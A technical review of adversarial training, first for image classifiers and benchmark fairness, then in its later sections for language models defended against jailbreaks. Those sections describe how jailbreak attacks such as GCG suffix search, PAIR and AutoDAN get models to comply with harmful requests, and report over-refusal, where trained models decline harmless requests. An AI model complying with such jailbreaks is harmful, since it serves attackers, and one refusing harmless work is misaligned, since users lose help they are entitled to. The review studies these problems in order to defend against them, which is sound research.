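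Some settings that matter on CIFAR-10 made little or no difference on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues varied weight decay and label smoothing around their defaults without affecting robustness, and weight averaging had little or no effect.

### Small images first

Image resolution is part of the factor c in the compute formula, and lowering it saves more compute than dropping an attack step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used this in their AdvXL approach to train ViT-g, a transformer with about a billion parameters. They trained on 5.12 billion images at 84 by 84 pixels, then on 38 million at 224 by 224 and 6 million at 336 by 336. They report using two and three attack steps, apparently two for the 84 by 84 images and three for the larger ones.

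ViT-g cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an 84-pixel image has 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256. Computation grows at least in proportion to the number of patches. The first stage took more than 90% of the total compute, and running it at 224 pixels instead of 84 would have made the whole run take over six times as much. The actual run took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs according to the compute formula, only about twice as many as Bartoldson's largest CIFAR-10 run.

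The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record. The result shows that small images are good enough for most of the training, but we can't tell how much using them reduces robustness, because network size, the amount of data and the low-resolution stages all changed at once.

Resolution also matters at test time. Singh and colleagues trained only at 224 pixels, but all their networks were most robust at 256 or 288. Testing size B at 256 pixels raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3% without further training, although each prediction takes about 30% more computation. At ε = 8/255, the gain was only 0.6 points.

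Large runs can be unstable even with more data. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled up both networks and synthetic images for ImageNet and saw the loss begin to oscillate, which led to overfitting. Few projects have enough compute to investigate such failures at this scale, but others can reuse networks that have already been trained. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses AdvXL networks as image encoders for models that combine images and text.

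## How much of the reported robustness gain comes from the tricks?

A robustness score depends on the network, training data, settings and test attack, as well as the proposed method. If a new method beats an old one by three points, any of these could be the reason. Changing the weight decay can shift robust accuracy by more than that, so readers can't credit the method without knowing how the other settings compared.

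### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest fair test is to train the same network on the same data with each method, changing nothing else. The test should use several random seeds, because single runs vary by a few tenths of a point even when nothing goes wrong. It should also use an attack strong enough to expose gradient masking.

Identical settings can still favor one method, so researchers need to tune each method equally for a fair comparison, which papers rarely do. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions of its own method, trains each once and reports the best. With the standard deviation of 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues measured, the best of the ten runs will score about 0.35 points above the average by luck alone, an advantage that a baseline trained only once doesn't have.

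Real tuning gains can be larger. On CIFAR-100, Pan first lowered the weight of the nuclear-norm penalty to 1 and averaged 26.10% under AutoAttack, below LIET's 26.64% in the FastAT Benchmark. Pan then raised the average to 27.15% by adjusting the two loss weights. This 1.05-point gain is about twice the final lead over LIET, which Pan did not retune.

### The settings behind 21 published methods

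The survey by Pang and colleagues records how far earlier work was from this standard. It covers 21 methods for CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Values in the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1×10⁻⁴ in four, 2×10⁻⁴ in nine, 5×10⁻⁴ in eight |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 in fourteen, 0.01 in three, other values or a cycle in four |
| Batch size | 128 in eleven, 256 in five, between 32 and 200 in five |
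| Early stopping of training | Two methods |
| Early stopping of the attack | Two methods |

Two methods picked at random from this list use the same weight decay only a third of the time. Only three of the 21 methods agree on every setting in the survey, including the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule. They are the original PGD-AT, Free training and a 2020 method by Lee and colleagues. The survey's main table omits some differences, such as how the attack chooses its random starting point and whether batch normalisation runs in train or evaluation mode during the attack.

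This doesn't mean that every published gain was spurious. A team that retrains its baseline with its own settings can make a fair comparison, even if those settings are unusual. Comparing scores or downloaded models from different papers can be unfair because the settings may differ.

Leaderboards use the same test for every model but let each team choose how to train its own. The best-known one, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), tests more than 120 models with AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. A high rank is therefore good evidence that a model is robust, but much weaker evidence that its training method is better than the others.

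### Did early stopping match everything else?

Pang and colleagues note that, in earlier benchmarks, PGD-AT with early stopping matched almost all the improvements proposed since, including TRADES. Rice and colleagues showed that choosing the right checkpoint has a large effect, but early stopping alone doesn't explain this result. Their PGD-AT runs were more robust than the original ones even without early stopping, and the TRADES code already stopped early.

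The best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues was 11 points more robust than the wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues. Early stopping accounts for 8.2 of those points, and the other 2.8 must come from differences in the training settings or in the attack used for testing.

One of those settings was weight decay. Rice and colleagues used 5×10⁻⁴, while TRADES used 2×10⁻⁴. The original comparison had favoured TRADES because only TRADES stopped early, and the later one favoured PGD-AT because it had the better weight decay. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the results under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with batch normalisation in train mode:

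| Network and weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES | Robust accuracy, TRADES minus PGD-AT | Clean accuracy, TRADES minus PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, 2×10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% | +2.22 | −1.64 |
| WRN-34-10, 5×10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 | −2.03 |
| WRN-34-20, 2×10⁻⁴ | 49.03% | 51.18% | +2.15 | −2.23 |
| WRN-34-20, 5×10⁻⁴ | 53.26% | 54.22% | +0.96 | −1.10 |

TRADES is more robust than PGD-AT in every row. But if PGD-AT gets the larger weight decay and TRADES keeps its original settings, PGD-AT scores higher, with 52.19% against 51.54% on WRN-34-10. Raising the weight decay adds 2.9 to 4.2 points in this table, more than the 1.0 to 2.2 points gained by switching from PGD-AT to TRADES.

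TRADES loses about as much clean accuracy as it gains in robustness. Its weight β controls this tradeoff, and PGD-AT has no equivalent. Some of TRADES's remaining advantage may therefore come from giving up clean accuracy for robustness rather than from improving the tradeoff between them.

### Retuning TRADES

Pang and colleagues write that changing the weight decay of TRADES from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ improved AutoAttack accuracy by about four points and clean accuracy by about one. Their own results contain six such comparisons, and most of the gains are smaller:

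| Network, ε and batch normalisation mode | 2×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, 0.031, train | 51.52% | 53.51% | 1.99 |
| WRN-34-10, 0.031, evaluation | 51.85% | 54.64% | 2.79 |
| WRN-34-10, 8/255, train | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.89 |
| WRN-34-10, 8/255, evaluation | 51.54% | 53.80% | 2.26 |
| WRN-34-20, 8/255, train | 51.18% | 54.22% | 3.04 |
| WRN-34-20, 8/255, evaluation | 50.59% | 54.39% | 3.80 |

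The average gain is 2.8 points. The figures in the text match only the last row, where clean accuracy also rose by 0.95 points.

Comparing results at the two values of ε gives a rough idea of the noise. An ε of 0.031 is about 7.9/255, 1% less than 8/255. Robust accuracy falls by an average of about four points for each 1/255 added to ε, so the smaller value should raise the score by about 0.4 points. For the four recipes on WRN-34-10 in this table, the actual change ranged from −0.3 to +0.8. Individual gains could therefore be off by half a point or more, but noise can't explain six gains of two points or more in the same direction.

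This change alone was enough to produce a leading model. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the top five RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 without extra data. Fourth is a WRN-34-20 from Pang's group with 86.43% clean and 54.39% robust accuracy, the same figures as the retuned TRADES network in the last row. With the old weight decay, that network would have scored 50.59% robust accuracy, about three points below fifth place.

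### What weight averaging adds to PGD-AT

The FastAT Benchmark includes PGD-AT both with and without weight averaging. The gain in robustness is large on all three datasets, and clean accuracy falls:

| Dataset | AutoAttack, without → with averaging | Gain | Clean accuracy, without → with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% → 50.49% | 6.16 | 85.35% → 82.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.44% → 26.90% | 5.46 | 59.11% → 57.62% |
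| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.04% → 19.77% | 2.73 | 51.37% → 48.07% |

For comparison, N-FGSM and NuAT are 2.3 points apart on CIFAR-10, although they belong to different families of methods. A paper that used averaging for its own method but not for its baseline could therefore report a large gain even if its method were no better. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the benchmark's 19 fast methods clearly beat PGD-AT without averaging, but none beats PGD-AT with averaging.

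The unaveraged row was almost certainly trained without averaging, although Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method. PGD-AT without averaging used 0.08 to 0.09 GB less memory than the averaged version on every dataset, even though Tiny-ImageNet needs over three times as much memory in total as the others. A fixed difference suggests stored weights rather than images or activations, and this one is about twice the 0.045 GB that one copy of ResNet-18's weights takes.

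According to the project page by Pan and Yao, each run loads a shared settings file and then a settings file specific to its method. The PGD-AT file could therefore turn averaging off, but it could also change other settings, such as label smoothing. If it does, the gains in the table are not due to averaging alone.

The baseline also looks weak. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% under AutoAttack with PGD-AT on the same ResNet-18 architecture, without averaging or label smoothing. Both groups used the same batch size, weight decay and initial or peak learning rate of 0.1, and both say that they kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. Yet the scores differ by 4.2 points:

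| Learning-rate schedule | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle over 100 epochs (Pan and Yao) | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| Abrupt drop at epoch 100 of 110 (Pang and colleagues) | 48.51% | – |

The learning-rate schedule is the most visible difference. A one-cycle schedule lowers the rate gradually, so the network spends many epochs at low rates, where robust overfitting tends to occur. Pang's runs end soon after their learning rate drops. Rice and colleagues found that gradual schedules reached lower peak robustness than an abrupt drop. If Pan and Yao trained with fewer than ten attack steps, that could also contribute. Label smoothing is an unlikely cause because it slightly raised robustness in Pang's tests.

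The benchmark's unaveraged network is also 2.8 points more accurate on clean images than Pang's. High clean accuracy with low robustness is typical of a network that has overfitted late in training. The figures look more like a final checkpoint's than the best checkpoint's, although Pan and Yao report keeping the best one.

If Pang's run is the better baseline, a good schedule alone provides about two thirds of the gain that the benchmark seems to attribute to averaging, leaving a difference of 2.0 points. Averaging might add more or less than that to a run with Pang's schedule. Testing this combination with three seeds would take about six hours at the benchmark's training speed.

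### When contributions do not add up

Even a complete table may not give each trick a fixed share of the gain. Let f be the robust accuracy with a given set of tricks. For two tricks A and B, the interaction is

$$I = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

where ∅ means that neither is in use. If I is zero, each trick adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If it isn't, the contribution of A depends on whether the comparison already includes B.

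In experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, mixup reduced robustness when used without weight averaging but improved it when added after averaging. Someone who added mixup first would therefore credit averaging with the whole gain.

This also weakens Pan and Yao's argument that averaging and label smoothing favour no method in their benchmark because every method gets both. The argument holds only if the two tricks help all methods equally. Averaging can preserve a robust model for a while after the current weights have collapsed, so it probably helps unstable methods more than stable ones. The gaps between methods in the benchmark might be wider without averaging.

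### Better runs or more successful runs

Some tricks make a successful run more robust, while others raise the average only because fewer runs fail. If a method fails with probability q, its expected score is

$$(1-q)\,S + q\,F$$

where S is the average score of successful runs and F that of failed ones. A change in q can look like a big improvement in quality.

Pan's reset to the averaged weights raised average accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, but successful runs were no more robust than before. Without the reset, two runs averaged 50.67% and two collapsed to about 7.5%, for an overall average of 29.1%. With it, four runs averaged 50.45%.

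Reliability still matters when compute is limited. If half the runs of Pan's method failed, each success would take 2.1 hours on average, about as long as one run of PGD-AT. That would cancel all the time saved by single-step training, even before counting the time needed to detect the failures.

Failure rates are much harder to measure than scores. If n independent runs all succeed, the highest failure rate compatible with this result at the 95% level is the q for which n successes in a row would have a 5% probability:

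$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For four runs, q is 53%, the figure that Pan gives for his own experiment. Most of the benchmark's methods have only three seeds, which allows even higher failure rates:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Pan's comparison of runs with and without the reset is only weak evidence that the reset works. If the reset had no effect and two of the eight runs were bound to fail, both failures would fall in the group without the reset 21% of the time. His test of two reset thresholds on a single seed is stronger evidence, because only the earlier reset prevented the failure.

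Three seeds are more informative about the scores of stable methods. The 2.3-point difference between NuAT and N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 is about nine times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard error covers only random variation within one setup, and the two methods ranked in the opposite order in the *SORA* tests, which used different training settings.

### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

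Six fast methods in the benchmark beat averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10, but none does under AutoAttack. LIET, for example, leads by 1.6 points under PGD-10 and trails by 0.5 under AutoAttack. It still scores 50% under AutoAttack, so it does not look like a failed model. A moderate difference in how well PGD-10 works against two networks is enough to reverse their ranking.

Weak attacks can also exaggerate the effect of tricks. Pang and colleagues write in their abstract that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. They measured that drop with PGD-10, and under AutoAttack it is less than six points.

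AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, especially in models with unusual designs. Croce and colleagues therefore accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. For example, MeanSparse adds an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. An adaptive attack that replaced the operation with a smoother one when computing gradients then lowered the score to 42.25%, slightly below the best known result for the original network.

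Pan proposes another check, comparing which images different models classify correctly under attack. He ranked 500 images by how well they survived AutoAttack and measured the agreement between models with Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. The rankings from sixteen sound models agreed closely, with an average τ of 0.82, while a collapsed model scored only 0.386. Pan's own method scored 0.847, which he takes as evidence that its gain is genuine.

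This check can detect a broken model, but it is little help in judging a half-point lead. Ranking the images by their difficulty without any attack already gives an agreement of 0.79. Two models can rank images almost identically even when a small difference in their scores comes from masking on a few images.

### Training images that resemble the test set

Extra data can outweigh both methods and settings. In the 2021 leaderboard, two entries by Gowal and colleagues used the same WRN-70-16 architecture, but the one with external data reached 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the one without. Later entries added synthetic images on a much larger scale, including 50 million for the CIFAR-100 model that MeanSparse modified.

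Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that synthetic training images can inflate scores. They found that synthetic images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave about as much robustness as training on all of them. In their view, the network is in effect training on near-duplicates of the test images.

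The 1% result doesn't show how much of the full dataset's benefit is inflated. Its images were chosen for their similarity to the test set, whereas ordinary training on synthetic data uses no information about the test set. A generator that has learned what photographs of cats look like will also produce images close to many new photographs of cats. Robustness gained from those images would carry over to other test sets of the same kind.

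*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) supports this more favourable reading. Its experiment divided six million synthetic images into ten equal groups by how easily a trained discriminator could tell them from real ones. A ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 training images and the most realistic group was up to four points more robust than one trained on the least realistic group. The ranking measured closeness to the CIFAR-10 distribution rather than to particular test images, so realistic images can help without any near-duplicates.

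To distinguish the two explanations, a team could split the test set in half, select the synthetic images most similar to one half, train on them and test on both halves. If robustness rises equally on both, the images are useful because they are realistic. If it rises mainly on the half used for selection, Pan and colleagues are right to call the gain an information advantage.

### What new methods add

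Single-step training provides the strongest evidence that methods matter. In the benchmark, plain FGSM with averaging, label smoothing and the best checkpoint reaches only 37.3% on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM reaches 47.8% with the same tricks and about the same training time. The 10.5-point gain comes from changing how the attack starts and whether the code clips the result, and it is larger than the gain from averaging in PGD-AT.

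Smaller differences between methods also remain when they are trained with the same settings. FGSM-PGI beats N-FGSM by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, well beyond the variation between seeds. FGSM-PGI and the benchmark come from different groups, so there is less reason to suspect favourable tuning than with LIET. However, FGSM-PGI's runs take 29–37% longer than N-FGSM's.

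For multi-step training, the best-controlled evidence is the advantage of one to two points for TRADES at equal weight decay. The 2021 leaderboard hints at a larger advantage for adversarial weight perturbation, a method by Wu, Xia and Wang that alters the weights as well as the images during training. It scored 56.17% with a WRN-34-10. On the same architecture, Pang's best combination of tricks brought PGD-AT to 53.01%, and retuned TRADES reached 53.83%.

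That comparison has the usual weakness of leaderboards, since the teams chose their own schedules and settings. Another result on the same list is a reason not to give the new method all the credit. Gowal and colleagues mainly combined and tuned existing ingredients, such as weight averaging and activation functions, and reached 56.82% with a WRN-34-20, 2.4 points more than Pang's retuned TRADES on that architecture.

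## Do the same problems and remedies appear in language models?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a model will often comply when an attacker rewords the request or adds a string of odd text to it. Researchers call such prompts jailbreaks. As with images, finding the attacks takes most of the computation in adversarial training against jailbreaks, and the usual remedy is again to replace a slow attack with a few gradient steps. Unlike with images, the typical failure is that the model becomes robust by refusing harmless requests or writing worse answers. It seldom loses its robustness suddenly.

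### Why searching for adversarial text takes so much compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only keep a token or replace it with another, so PGD does not work directly on text. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

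The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG (Zou et al., 2023), which adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix in steps. In each step, GCG uses a gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. Replacing a token is a large change, so the gradient only roughly predicts its effect, and GCG has to run the model on many candidates to find a good one. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) tested models with 500 GCG steps and 64 candidates per step, which requires 32,000 forward passes per prompt in addition to the gradient computations.

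In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, the first adversarial training method for language models. It keeps a pool of adversarial prompts and improves them with a few GCG steps at a time, which avoids a full search for every weight update. Most of its computation still goes into testing candidate prompts.

### Attacking embeddings instead of text

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the perturbation δ that makes a harmful answer h to the request x most likely:

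$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; \log p_\theta\big(h \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here E(x) is the sequence of embeddings, and ε is the maximum length of each token's perturbation δᵢ. Fu and Wang used ten steps of length 0.01 with ε = 0.05.

The table compares the attacks on one training prompt. It counts a forward pass as one unit and a gradient step as two, and assumes texts of equal length.

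| Attack | Units | Relative to the embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps on embeddings | 20 | 1 |
| Five GCG steps with 64 candidates | 330 | 17 |
| Five GCG steps with 512 candidates | 2,570 | 129 |
| 500 GCG steps with 64 candidates | 33,000 | 1,650 |

R2D2's short searches resemble the rows with five steps, so attacking embeddings should take one or two orders of magnitude less computation per prompt.

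Fu and Wang's complete CAT runs on models with about seven billion parameters took 13 to 16 minutes and 60 weight updates. Only 8 of the 64 examples in each batch were harmful requests that needed an attack. By the same count, training with the attack takes about 1.8 times as much compute as ordinary training, compared with nearly eight times for ten-step PGD-AT on images.

Training on the perturbed embeddings helps against jailbreaks in practice, even though they don't correspond to any real text. For Vicuna-7B, CAT lowered the success rate of GCG from 84.6% to 12.6%. It also lowered the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the whole request, from 64.4% to 7.8%.

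Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation based on a linear transformer, a simplified network that solves a regression problem from N examples in its prompt. If an attacker alters M of the examples by up to ρ, the network's error after training on perturbed embeddings is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} + \text{constant}$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε in training lowers the bound, so robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to altered inputs. But for a fixed embedding matrix, the trained network's prediction, as given by the formula, also shrinks to zero as ε grows. With a very large ε, the network gives the same answer to every question and no attack can change it, so a low bound doesn't show that a model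 is useful.

### The four parts of the loss

Methods differ in detail, but a typical training loss looks like this:

$$-\lambda_1\log p_\theta(s\mid E(x)+\delta^{*}) + \lambda_2\log p_\theta(h\mid E(x)+\delta^{*}) - \lambda_3\log p_\theta(a\mid q) + \lambda_4\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}\big)$$

- The first term raises the probability of a safe answer s to the attacked request.
- The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer h.
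- The third is the usual loss on an ordinary request q and its answer a.
- The last penalises differences between the model's probabilities and those of the original model, $p_{\theta_0}$.

CAT uses the first three terms and gives the first two the same weight. Each part guards against a different failure.

Without the safe-answer term, the loss penalises the harmful answer but favours no particular alternative, so nonsense would lower it just as well as a polite refusal would.

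The harmful-answer term matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The safe-answer term trains the model only after it has begun to refuse, so the harmful-answer term is needed to cover cases where a harmful answer has already begun. Without it, an attack that produces the first few harmful words may get the rest of the answer too.

The language-model version of constant prediction is refusing every request, and training on ordinary data prevents it. Fu and Wang trained on the answer "Sorry, I can't do that." for every harmful request. A model that gave this answer to everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, note that CAT needs ordinary data to keep the model from refusing safe prompts.

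The comparison with the original model limits changes that the ordinary examples don't cover. Those examples contain only one recorded answer per request, so the model's wording or knowledge could change in ways that don't raise the loss on them. CAPO, a second method from Xhonneux and colleagues, relies on this kind of comparison and uses no ordinary data. It measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the safe answer over the harmful one, and penalises the squared difference between that increase and a fixed target. Once the increase reaches the target, the loss does not push it higher.

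The harmful-answer term in CAT has no such stopping point. Lowering a token's probability from 10% to 1% reduces the loss by 2.3, and so does lowering it from 1% to 0.1%. Training can keep reducing the loss this way at the expense of the other terms, which degrades the model's ordinary text. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs for both adversarial terms. Once a term falls below its cut-off, its gradient is reduced to a thousandth of its usual size.

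The choice of cut-off can greatly affect quality. Fu and Wang measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model, Davinci-003. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, corrected for answer length. Vicuna-7B scored 76.9% before adversarial training and 23.6% after CAT with the original cut-offs of 0.5 for the safe answer and −5 for the harmful one. With milder cut-offs of 1 and −3, which stop training earlier, it scored 36.7%, so most of the loss remained. The milder cut-offs also raised the scores of three other models and barely changed Llama 2's, but they lowered Llama 3.1's from 52.5% to 45.7%.

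### A worked example with internal activations

An attack can also perturb the activations in deeper layers, a variant called latent adversarial training. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use it to stop models from repeating private details in the documents they process. The unwanted answer is therefore a name or an address instead of harmful instructions, but the loss has the same four parts. They trained three models with seven to nine billion parameters, all with these settings:

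| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | A small adapter with about 2.1% of the parameters; the original weights stay fixed |
| Layers under attack | Four, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the network's depth |
| Attack | Eight PGD steps with a rate of 0.001 and a maximum length (radius) of 2.0 |
| Weights of the four terms | 1 for safe answers, unwanted answers and ordinary data; 0.5 for the KL term |
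| Training length | 60 rounds with two weight updates each |
| Cut-off | Skip tokens of the unwanted answer with a log-probability below −5 |

The cut-off stops the model from training on unwanted tokens whose log-probability has already fallen to −5, a probability of 0.7%. It matters less here than it would in CAT, because Duddu and He penalise an unwanted token of probability p with −log(1 − p) instead of log p. This loss pushes the model's raw score for the token down with strength p, compared with 1 − p in CAT. At the cut-off, the push is 0.007 with this loss and 0.993 with CAT's. Even without a cut-off, this loss therefore has little effect on tokens that are already unlikely, as does R2D2's, which has the same form.

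The safe-answer term uses the unperturbed text, as the label term does in TRADES. The KL term compares the model's outputs with those of its original version, whereas in TRADES it compares the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs.

A radius of 2.0 is by itself a poor guide to the attack's strength. If each step had length 0.001, eight steps would move the activations by at most 0.008, far below the limit. If each step moved every coordinate by 0.001, as optimisers like Adam roughly do, a token with 4,096 coordinates could move by about 0.5. In either case, the radius would matter only with a random starting point or larger steps. In Fu and Wang's attack on embeddings, by contrast, five of the ten steps are enough to reach the limit. Anyone who reuses such settings would benefit from logging how far the perturbations move.

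Duddu and He report that their complete system leaks almost nothing and loses less than six points on general benchmarks. The system also uses a separate model to check each answer and rewrite it when necessary, so the leakage results don't measure the effect of adversarial training alone.

### ER-CAT and the missing zero

Fu and Wang also used their theory to propose a change to CAT. The bound is large when some singular values of the embedding matrix are much larger than others. With values of 1, 2 and 6 and a small ε, the fraction of fourth powers is about 1,313, while with 2, 3 and 4 it is only 22. Their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values:

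$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They compared CAT and ER-CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the attacks (lower is better) and the AlpacaEval score (higher is better).

| Model | Attack success, original model | Attack success, CAT → ER-CAT | AlpacaEval, original model | AlpacaEval, CAT → ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
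| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% → 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% → 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% → 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% → 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% → 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% → 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% → 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance of robustness and quality. They point to better answers from Vicuna and Mistral and greater robustness in Llama 2 and Qwen. But Gemma hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 lost 16 points of quality without becoming more robust. ER-CAT's penalty added 9–36% to the training time.

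Even where the results improved, the penalty's contribution is unclear, because ER-CAT also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1. That reduction alone should produce better text and somewhat less robustness, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. It doesn't explain why Llama 2 and Qwen became more robust.

Fu and Wang varied the penalty's weight β on two models and write that the results changed surprisingly little. They report results for β = 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, but not for zero. If the results don't depend on β between 0.2 and 1.0, the penalty may reach its full effect by 0.2, or it may have no effect. Only a run with β = 0 and an adversarial weight of 0.1 can distinguish these two cases. Training all six models this way would take less than an hour and a half at the published speeds.

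They attribute the small effect to AdamW, the optimiser, which rescales gradients. AdamW does cancel a change in the scale of the whole loss, but changing β alters the balance between the loss terms. The explanation could still hold if the penalty dominates the gradient of the embedding matrix, because changing β would then mostly rescale that gradient. The penalty did narrow the spread of the matrix's singular values, but the experiments don't show that this made the models more robust.

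The Vicuna results were unstable. GCG succeeded in 16.4% of attempts at β = 0.5, 30.0% at 0.6 and 17.0% at 0.8. The isolated jump at 0.6 looks more like variation between runs than an effect of β. If runs vary that much, part of the improvement on Llama 2, where GCG's success fell from 23.6% to 15.6%, could also be chance.

### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest prompts

CAT averages the adversarial loss over the prompts in a batch, so a few prompts that still succeed can get lost among many that fail. Zhang and colleagues propose WARDEN, which gives difficult prompts more weight. For B prompts with losses Lᵢ, it replaces the average with

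$$T\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/T}\Big)$$

The temperature T controls how uneven the weights are. If four prompts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the hardest prompt gets 25% of the weight in an ordinary average, 33% at T = 10 and 95% at T = 1. WARDEN either learns T during training or recalculates the best value for every batch, subject to a limit on how unequal the weights may be. Both options add very little computation, because the attack stays the same and the calculation involves only a handful of losses. Zhang and colleagues describe the computation needed for training as comparable to that of the existing methods.

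They added WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT, which combines embedding attacks with adversarial text. They tested four models on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The four tests used the plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG, and AutoDAN, which searches for more natural-looking text. The attack success rates below are averages over these four tests. The harmless score measures how well the models follow 40 simple, harmless requests.

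| Model and base method | Attack success, base | Attack success, WARDEN with T learned / recalculated | Harmless score, base | Harmless score, WARDEN with T learned / recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% / 6.3% | 90% | 100% / 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% / 12.1% | 97.5% | 55% / 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3% | 0% / – | 97.5% | 100% / – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% / 5.8% | 100% | 95% / 95% |
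| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% / 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% / 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% / 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% / 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% / 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0% / 4.5% | 100% | 65% / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% / – | 90% | 100% / – |

The gain was clearest for Mistral with CAPO, where recalculating T halved the attack success rate and hardly changed the harmless score. When T was held fixed in an additional test on this pair, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than without WARDEN.

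Most of the other gains are small, and the choice of baseline affects them. Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT themselves but also tested the versions its developers published. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests against the retrained CAT model and 2.5% against the published one. Attacks on the published model succeeded 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% for WARDEN with T recalculated. On Zephyr, the averages were 5.0% for the published CAT model and 6.3% for the same WARDEN variant.

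Tuning may also have helped WARDEN, because Zhang and colleagues chose its additional settings separately for each model and base method but kept the published settings for the base methods. Each attack was tested on 40 requests, so the outcome of one request changes that attack's result by 2.5 percentage points.

Models that already resist attacks well leave little room for improvement. Llama 3's average attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 6.3% after retraining with CAT, and GCG alone succeeded on 9 of the 40 requests, up from 4. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that CAT made this model safer.

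### Refusal as a hidden training failure

Three of the lower attack success rates in the table came with a large drop in helpfulness. On Llama 3 with CAT, WARDEN with a learned T stopped every attack, but the harmless score fell from 100% to 65%. On Zephyr with CAPO, learning T reduced attack success by only 2.9 points but reduced the harmless score by 42.5 points. Recalculating T reduced them by 10.5 and 50 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues call this over-refusal.

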